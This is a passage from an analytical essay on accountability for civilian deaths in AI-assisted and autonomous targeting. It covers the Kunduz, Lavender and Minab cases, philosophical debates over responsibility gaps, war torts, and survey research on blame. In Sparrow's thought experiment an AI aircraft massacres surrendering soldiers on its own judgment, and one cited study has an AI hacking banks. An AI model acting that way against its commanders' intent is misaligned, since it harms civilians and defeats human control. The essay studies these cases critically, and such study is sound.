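On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, puts the deaths at 42 or more and compares the strike with later American errors. No autonomous function chose the target. The crew had taken off in a hurry without the list of protected sites, and some of their communications had failed. The aircraft's sensors first pointed at an empty field, so the crew looked for a building that matched a verbal description of the intended target and picked the hospital.

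The case also shows that a recall can fail even when people control everything. The attack began at 2:08 a.m., and the charity telephoned the American military at 2:20. According to the American commander in Afghanistan, headquarters did not realise the mistake until 2:37, 17 minutes after the call, when the gunship had already stopped firing. If the colonel's recall also took 17 minutes instead of two, the chance of a mistaken attack in the refugee example would rise from 17 per cent to about 69 per cent.

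The military's investigation found violations of the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. The military disciplined 16 people, among them a general, through measures including suspension, removal from command and letters of reprimand. Nobody faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, who announced the findings, said that people generally reserve the term "war crime" for intentional acts. Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an independent inquiry but did not get one.

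The discipline was more severe than after the Vincennes or Patriot incidents. The absence of a machine to blame may explain this, but the charity's prominence could explain it equally well. The Pentagon punished nobody after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, also because people had misidentified a target.

### The dispute over Lavender

Lavender is a decision-support case because Israeli officers, rather than the software, ordered the strikes. The intelligence officers who told Yuval Abraham about the 20-second approvals also said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army had checked a sample, found it about 90 per cent accurate, and then let officers rely on the list. For each name, officers often checked only that the target was a man. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people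 on it were wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone listed.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It says it has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and that the Lavender database is not a list of people whom troops may attack. It also says that analysts must examine each target independently and that officers must assess proportionality for each strike.

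The two accounts are partly compatible, because a rule can require an independent examination even if tired officers spend only 20 seconds on it. Abraham's sources are anonymous, but all six describe their own work. The military has described its rules but has not released evidence of how staff followed them. Access logs would resolve much of the disagreement, because they should record how long each officer had a file open and whether the officer looked at anything besides Lavender's recommendation. No independent investigator is known to have seen these logs, and Israel has announced no punishment over the system's use.

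### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. The local prosecutor's final count, lower than earlier ones, is 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The school stood on land that once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound.

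A Tomahawk launched at coordinates people chose is not an autonomous weapon, so any AI involvement in the Minab school strike came before launch. The fullest account comes from officials who described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg. As Chennamkulath (2026) relays their account in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the inquiry found outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. For years, satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts had noticed the change, but it never reached the main targeting database. The Decoder also reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

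Other insiders told Semafor, for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people who relied on old data were at fault, not the software. The Pentagon's main targeting program, Palantir's Maven Smart System, lets staff plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. But reviewers who saw only the outdated record had little reason to question it, whatever program displayed it.

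None of these accounts shows that an algorithm picked out the school by itself. The more plausible charge is that software let the military act on a bad record faster than people could check it. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, about 340 a day. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses at a hearing on 16 September warned Congress that human approval may not amount to control when AI shortens the time to intervene.

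Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon figures that put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures probably explain little about Minab, because the known error was in the record of the building's use.

The inquiry has been slow and secretive. President Trump at first blamed Iran for the attack. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, told a House committee that it "correlated" with an American strike. In July CNN reported that the military had put off a standard intelligence review, although investigators had interviewed service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month. In October Bloomberg reported that the inquiry had been almost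 finished for months, and that advisers to Hegseth had told staff to hold it until after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the findings by early December, and it has announced no punishment.

Outside investigators have had to work without the American records. Human Rights Watch (2026) verified 14 videos and photographs from the aftermath. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission rejected the explanation that missiles meant for the compound had hit the school by accident. Stale intelligence is therefore a more likely explanation than a stray missile, which is consistent with the leaked findings.

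The mission went further and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It acknowledged that the US government had not answered its requests for information. The State Department called the report not credible. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) also criticizes the reasoning as unpersuasive, but says American forces undoubtedly committed war crimes elsewhere in the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

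The finding against the state is much stronger than the criminal case against any individual. A state that leaves a school in its targeting database for ten years has not taken every feasible precaution. A criminal case requires a person who knew enough to be held liable. Some analysts apparently knew about the problem, but there is no public evidence that they approved the strike or told the people who did. Heller would expect knowledge and approval to be divided in this way when so many people are involved. The unpublished interviews and the database's edit history are the obvious places to look for a link between the two groups.

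Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Some targeting experts want software that compares each target with public maps and flags conflicts for a person to review. Such a check might well have caught the school, since public information about it was available, but someone would still need time to look. Spending ten minutes on each of 340 targets a day would take about 57 hours of work, which seven or eight people could do.

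## Whether moral responsibility can move with control

Investigators established a good deal about what went wrong on the Vincennes, in the Patriot batteries and over Kunduz, but no court convicted anyone. People can be morally to blame without having committed a crime, for example when they break a promise to a dying friend. Philosophers have argued since the early 2000s about whether commanders who use autonomous weapons are to blame for the harm the weapons do, or whether handing control to a machine can leave nobody to blame.

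### Control, knowledge and freedom

It is usually fair to blame someone for harm only if they had some control over what happened, knew or should have known what they were doing, and were free to act differently. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, illustrate control with a driver whose wheel comes off. If she drove carefully, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault, she is blameless. Devitt (2022) explains that people who lacked the relevant information are also blameless, unless they prevented themselves from getting it. Someone who acts under coercion is not to blame either.

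The colonel who releases the 12 munitions no longer controls which vehicle they attack, but still decides where and when they attack, and whether to attack at all. The colonel knows roughly how often the munitions make mistakes, but not which truck they will mistake for a target. The operator who launches them on the major's order has less freedom than either officer.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists four responsibility gaps that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished in 2021. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain a decision, no explanation from public bodies to citizens, or nobody aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm. An army could have a colonel who is clearly to blame for the driver's death and still be unable to explain why the software selected that truck.

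### The commander who chooses to delegate

On one view, delegating control to a machine transfers no blame to it, because a machine cannot bear any. Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* treats autonomous weapons as sophisticated tools that are autonomous only in the sense that somebody has authorised them to act. On this account, whoever authorised them is responsible for the result.

His example is the Captor, an American naval mine from the late 1970s that launched a torpedo when it detected a submarine. The navy said the mine could tell Soviet submarines from other ships by their sound. Like every weapon, it must have made some mistakes, but the people who laid it chose the place and time and could keep it away from busy shipping lanes. The colonel makes much the same choice by drawing the search area.

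Schieman also argues that commanders are to blame if they fail to notice that a subordinate is unfit to kill. Steven Green, an American private in Iraq, took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl and shot her parents and six-year-old sister. Before the murders, he had told his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. He had also said so four times in a mental health screening, yet he remained a soldier. Green's guilt does not reduce that of his superiors. Similarly, whether or not anyone else is to blame, a commander who releases munitions despite reports that they often attack trucks is to blame for trusting them.

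Refusing to delegate can also be wrong. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, argues that a commander who rejects a more precise AI-enabled weapon for a less discriminating human process accepts avoidable harm "for the sake of moral safety". If artillery would kill an average of five civilians per mission and AI-enabled munitions would kill an average of one civilian every five missions, a colonel who chose artillery out of unease would have to justify the additional deaths.

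Critics object that Schieman's view is unfair to a commander who took every reasonable care. Schieman replies "so much the worse for fairness", because command has always been a heavy burden and commanders are uniquely able to set the conditions for lawful killing. But his examples do not support holding such a commander responsible. Green's superiors had plenty of warning, the navy could find out where merchant ships sailed, and the colonel in the heavy-traffic version also had a warning. The colonel in the changed-software version had no warning, and is much more like the driver whose wheel came off.

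### When there may be nobody to blame

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience create a "responsibility gap". Their behaviour changes over time, so their designers and users may not be able to predict or control it well enough to deserve blame, and it makes little sense to blame the machine.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, without any targeting error. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden, or it may be avenging other robots. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

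Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commander or the machine, and rejects all three. He compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home, and argues that nobody can punish a machine because it can't suffer. He concludes that blaming the commander would sometimes make officers entirely responsible for "actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

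Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong however well they performed. He thinks a just war requires that someone can take responsibility for each death. Otherwise an army treats its enemies "like vermin", and grieving relatives cannot learn who was responsible and why. Blameless accidents happen in every war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He sees the same fault in anti-personnel mines.

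This argument covers fewer weapons than it may seem. Sparrow's aircraft acts on something like its own desires, beliefs and values, and he accepts that weapons that only guide themselves to a target raise no new ethical questions. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, note that the semi-autonomous and remotely operated military robots of their time fell outside the argument because people were still responsible for programming or activating them. The 12 munitions search for one kind of vehicle, and their hitting a truck by mistake looks more like the failure of a tool than a decision to commit an atrocity.

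A commander can also be responsible for a machine that really does keep learning. A commander who knows that nobody can predict what a weapon will do can keep it away from people. If the colonel let the munitions rewrite their own target profile in flight and they began attacking trucks, the colonel would be to blame for taking an obvious risk.

Sparrow's case is stronger if years of excellent results had given the commander every reason to trust the machine. That commander may well be blameless, but so is one whose well-trained soldier suddenly murders a prisoner. The soldier is to blame for the murder, though, whereas the machine cannot be blamed for what it does. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) later accepted that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, although he still thought there was something wrong with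 it.

### Sharing responsibility across the organisation

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command solves Sparrow's problem. Armies already distribute responsibility among people at different levels, who limit what those below them may do. If an autonomous weapon operates within that system, its creators and its military and civilian superiors can share responsibility for its actions.

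*The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024), a policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, starts from a similar premise, that an army can apply accountability or fail to at every step before an attack. The term "accountability surface" refers to the degree to which the people involved can answer for undue harm.

People can share responsibility without each having less of it. If the colonel and the major both know that 200 civilian vehicles are on the road, and both go ahead without a good reason, each may be fully to blame.

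Some harm is easier to see at the level of the whole army. The political scientist Neta Crawford, whose work Devitt draws on, distinguishes genuine accidents from deaths that an army's rules, procedures and training make likely and deaths that the army foresees and accepts as a military necessity. She argues that armies often wrongly treat deaths caused by their systems as accidents. One colonel's munitions hitting one truck on a quiet road may look like bad luck, but if 50 colonels carry out the same mission, the army should expect about ten mistaken attacks, and it accepted that number when it approved the weapon for those conditions.

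Blame is harder to assign when several people each do something slightly wrong. Suppose that in the changed-software version a programmer forgets to mention that the update affects how the munitions recognise trucks, a manager cuts the test from 50 vehicles to 10, and a staff officer fails to forward the notice. If an update is blocked only when the software makes at least two mistakes in the test, a test with 10 vehicles would catch this fault about 26 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for a test with 50. None of the three people did anything terrible, and it seems excessive to blame any of them for the driver's death.

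Crawford argues that the military organisation is itself a moral agent. Devitt adopts this as a premise, but acknowledges the objection that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame. Suppose a failure occurs because a manager shortened a test. The army can still do much of what people expect of a guilty person, such as admitting the failure, apologising and making sure that nobody shortens the test again. But if an inquiry finds only that the army was at fault, the manager may never hear about the consequences.

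### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that a truly autonomous robot could leave nobody to blame, but they think a person of high military or political standing could volunteer to take responsibility. That person would sign what they call a "blank check" covering whatever the robots did, even if the person had no causal link to it apart from the agreement. Signing would be a condition of holding a prestigious office.

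They compare the agreement to language, in which a word stands for a thing only because people agree that it does. Making someone take the blame without consent is scapegoating, but they argue that informed consent can make the same arrangement fair. They claim only that somebody can be responsible if armies use such robots, and do not endorse using them.

The proposal has practical advantages. The public would know before a war who would answer for the weapons, and a minister who had signed would have a strong reason to ask about the tests. In the changed-software version, the driver's family would have someone to hold responsible even if nobody had done anything seriously wrong.

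But a signature can't make someone guilty. If a mother offered to go to prison for a murder her son committed, a court that accepted her offer would punish the wrong person. A more modest version of the proposal avoids this problem. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan must pay if the friend defaults, despite having done nothing wrong. Similarly, an official could take on a duty to explain the driver's death, arrange compensation and perhaps resign, without being to blame for it. Australia's rule that one named official answers for a system's outcomes is close to this.

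Even the modest version requires informed consent, which is difficult to give for behaviour that nobody can foresee. Devitt's advance control directive reduces this difficulty by stating and limiting what the commander accepts. The consent must also be free, but a captain whose career depends on signing may have little real choice, unlike a politician who can turn down a ministry.

### Making the state or the manufacturer pay

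In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts", which would make a state responsible when its autonomous weapon seriously violated the law of armed conflict, even if no individual had acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which the law awards compensation rather than a prison sentence. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that the proposal responds to the problem that the machine carrying out the attack cannot form criminal intent. In 2022 Crootof extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks.

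The driver's family would not have to prove what the colonel knew. The state would also have a financial reason to prevent mistakes. Suppose every mistaken attack kills one person and the state must pay $500,000 for each death. If 50 units carry out the mission on a quiet road, the state should expect to pay about $5 million with the approved software and $50 million with the faulty update. Driving 50 vehicles past a test munition would cost far less.

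Claims over landmines are a partial precedent, since landmines also kill without anyone choosing the victim. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) describes how a commission examined claims that Eritrea and Ethiopia were liable for civilian deaths and injuries from anti-personnel mines in their war of 1998 to 2000. It may be impossible to find out which soldier laid a particular mine, but much easier to establish which army held the ground.

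States could also make manufacturers pay for harm without proof of fault, as many countries already do for defective consumer goods. This makes sense if the company's update caused the mistakes, because the company could have found the flaw much more easily than the colonel. The company would probably raise its prices to cover the risk, so the state would still bear some of the cost. American law would need to change, because courts there often protect contractors from liability if they built equipment to the government's specifications and warned it of known dangers.

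Compensation leaves some moral questions open. Taxpayers fund it, and a rich state might treat civilian deaths as a running cost. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* warns that a state could meet every evidentiary requirement for attribution under international law yet disclose nothing at home. The relatives Sparrow has in mind would then receive money without an explanation. A treaty could address this by requiring states to publish the cause of each mistaken attack when they pay.

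People can also owe something to victims without being guilty. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would think something was wrong with him if he felt no worse about it than a bystander. For the same reason, the colonel in the changed-software version could visit the truck driver's family and apologise without admitting wrongdoing.

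### Operators who take the blame for a system

The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By absorbing the blame, the person protects the system, and often the organisation behind it.

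Devitt discusses a 2018 accident in which an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, identifying a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact and switching to "other" at 1.5 seconds. It sounded an alert at 0.2 seconds. Uber had made the safety settings less sensitive to reduce distracting alarms, and had cut the staff in each test car from two to one. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

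The driver was partly to blame, since she could have put the phone away. But Uber had left her alone for hundreds of miles to watch a system that rarely failed. Researchers have known since the 1940s, from studies of British radar operators, that people miss more signals the longer they keep watch.

Armies often blame civilian deaths on a few "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make decisions in war. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whom a military puts in a situation where they cannot decide properly. An operator who has eight seconds to approve each target and sees only what the software displays fits this description. Devitt expects society to punish such operators because it wants to hold someone responsible. The operators may also blame themselves far too much and suffer moral injury, or stop feeling responsible at all.

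Orders can weaken the feeling of responsibility. *Only giving orders?* describes two experiments in which people who chose an action freely perceived a shorter interval between the action and its effect than people who acted under orders. Psychologists treat a shorter perceived interval as an indirect sign that people feel more in control. Soldiers who feel less in control may be less likely to object, though they are not necessarily less to blame.

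Devitt also treats the punishments after the Kunduz hospital strike as an example of a moral crumple zone. Kunduz fits the term less well than the Uber case does, because the military also disciplined a general. But the aircrew lacked the list of protected sites, and the military never answered Médecins Sans Frontières' question about who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible.

To find such problems early, Devitt would ask operators at which points in a decision they felt responsible, capable and free to use their own judgement. If most said they never felt able to reject a target, the army could not honestly describe their approval as a safeguard. In a 2026 essay in The Forge, an Australian Defence website, Nicholas Carroll proposes training commanders to treat questioning a machine's output as good leadership rather than insubordination.

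### Measuring a person's causal share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) use information theory to measure how much an operator contributes to a decision that a machine has largely prepared. They calculate how uncertain the final action would still be to someone who knew everything the machine had detected and recommended. The model assumes that this remaining uncertainty comes from the operator.

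For a system that classifies objects and leaves the decision to a person, the formula is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final action, attacking or not attacking, and Y is the machine's classification. H(Z) is the entropy of Z, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is the negative of the sum, over the possible actions, of each action's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability. Entropy is 0 when the action is certain and 1 when both actions are equally likely. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the action once the classification is known. The result runs from 0, when the machine fully determines the action, to 1, when the action is independent of the machine.

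Suppose the software examines 100 vehicles and labels 50 of them as targets. The operator attacks 45 of those 50, and 5 of the 50 that the software rejected. That is half of all the vehicles, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The operator departs from the software's advice one time in ten, so H(Z | Y) is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The operator's causal share is therefore 47 per cent.

| What the operator does | Remaining uncertainty | Causal share |
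|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 0 bits | 0% |
| Departs from it one time in ten | 0.47 bits | 47% |
| Departs from it one time in four | 0.81 bits | 81% |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 bit | 100% |

The operator's share is much lower when the software has already ruled out almost everything. In heavy traffic, with 4 air-defence vehicles and 200 trucks, an operator who approves every correct target and stops 7 in 10 mistakes has a share of about 15 per cent. On the quiet road, the same operator's share is about 6 per cent.

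Douer and Meyer also calculated the share for an ideal operator, who is perfectly rational and knows exactly how reliable the machine is. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at distinguishing targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent. If they are equally good, the share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are accurate and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor. If the model leaves out time pressure, an operator who must approve each attack can have the same share as one who can only stop it. Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a person in the loop does not guarantee that the person has much influence.

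A causal share doesn't measure blame. An operator who decides by tossing a coin scores 100 per cent, and one who approves every target without looking scores 0 per cent, but both behave outrageously if the second had time to look. The formula leaves out what people intended, what they should have known and whether they were free to refuse. It also leaves out the colonel who chose the road, and because it averages over many decisions, it can't show who was at fault for one particular truck. It is most useful as a warning. If an operator's share is close to zero even when the operator does everything right, it would be unfair to make that person answer for the system's mistakes.

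Causal shares also need not add up to 100 per cent. Another measure, which Douer and Meyer discuss, scores each person 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make that person's action decisive. The driver would have lived if the colonel had refused to authorise the attack, or if the major had refused to release the munitions, so N is 0 for both and each gets the full score of 1.

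### How people divide the blame

Few philosophers think today's machines can be morally to blame, but the public is less sure. Kneer and Christen gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story based on Sparrow's. A general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot was an experienced human in some versions and an AI system in others. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how responsible the pilot and the general were.

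Participants held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI, but still less responsible than they held the human pilot. They also held the AI morally responsible, with average ratings above the midpoint in the United States and Germany and close to it in Japan. The average for the pilot and the general together did not differ significantly between the versions. In effect, the general took on some of the blame a human pilot would have received, and some went to a machine that cannot be held accountable. The AI in the story killed deliberately, so people might react differently to an attack on a misidentified truck.

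*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports survey experiments on how a representative sample of the US public assigns blame when drones kill civilians by mistake. The more autonomous the drone, the less people blamed its operator. This is some evidence against the fear that operators will always become moral crumple zones, although an army that wants to protect a weapons programme may be less forgiving than the public.

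Blame may also depend on who carries out the final act. In one part of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI told a person to make money, and the person chose to do so by hacking banks. The 86 participants gave the person an average blame score of about 94 on a 100-point scale and the AI about 25. When the AI did the hacking, participants blamed it more than the person. If people react the same way to weapons, they may blame an autonomous weapon more than the colonel whose general instruction it carried out.

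*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment in which launching a drone strike endangered a child and cancelling it risked a terrorist attack. Participants blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. An operator who expects more blame for cancelling has a reason not to use the recall.

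Other results conflict. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. Blame evidently depends heavily on the scenario. These experiments can show who might escape blame, though not who deserves it. Kneer and Christen cite one by Till Feier and colleagues, in which superiors escaped punishment more easily by delegating a task to a machine than to a person.

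### Where the positions part

Much of the philosophical dispute depends on whether foreseeing a kind of harm is enough to make someone morally responsible for it. The colonel knew that the munitions might hit a truck, but not which truck. In ordinary life this is usually enough, since a drunk driver is responsible for hitting someone even though he couldn't predict who would be in the road. Schieman relies on this kind of foresight, but Sparrow's example excludes it because nobody expected the aircraft to massacre prisoners. They can both be right about their own cases, since someone can expect a weapon to misidentify trucks without expecting it to take revenge.

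Foreseeing a harm does not make someone blameworthy if the risk was justified. A colonel who accepts an 18 per cent chance of a mistaken attack for a very good reason may have done nothing wrong, even if a driver dies. In the version where the tester lies about the rate, it would be fair to blame the colonel for failing to make an obvious check, but not for the lie. A war crimes court would give little weight to that failure.

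Champagne and Tonkens's proposal also depends on consent being able to replace control as a basis for responsibility. The loan guarantee suggests that consent can settle who must explain and pay, but not who did wrong. A state that adopted their proposal would need to keep these questions separate, because an official who has signed for everything is easy to blame for what others did wrong.

Schieman's willingness to be unfair would be easier to defend if it saved lives. People can become more careful when they know they will be blamed regardless of fault. A colonel who would lose command after any civilian death has a strong reason to wait for a quieter road. But the threat would not prevent a software error that the colonel cannot detect. It would also tempt the colonel to report the truck as an air-defence vehicle, and then nobody would look for the error.

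Too little blame also has dangers. John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but there is no appropriate person to punish. As Kneer and Christen explain, he fears that people will then pick a scapegoat or lose trust in the law. State compensation avoids punishing an innocent colonel, but it would deter careless approvals only if the responsible officials felt the cost, for instance through their own programme's budget.
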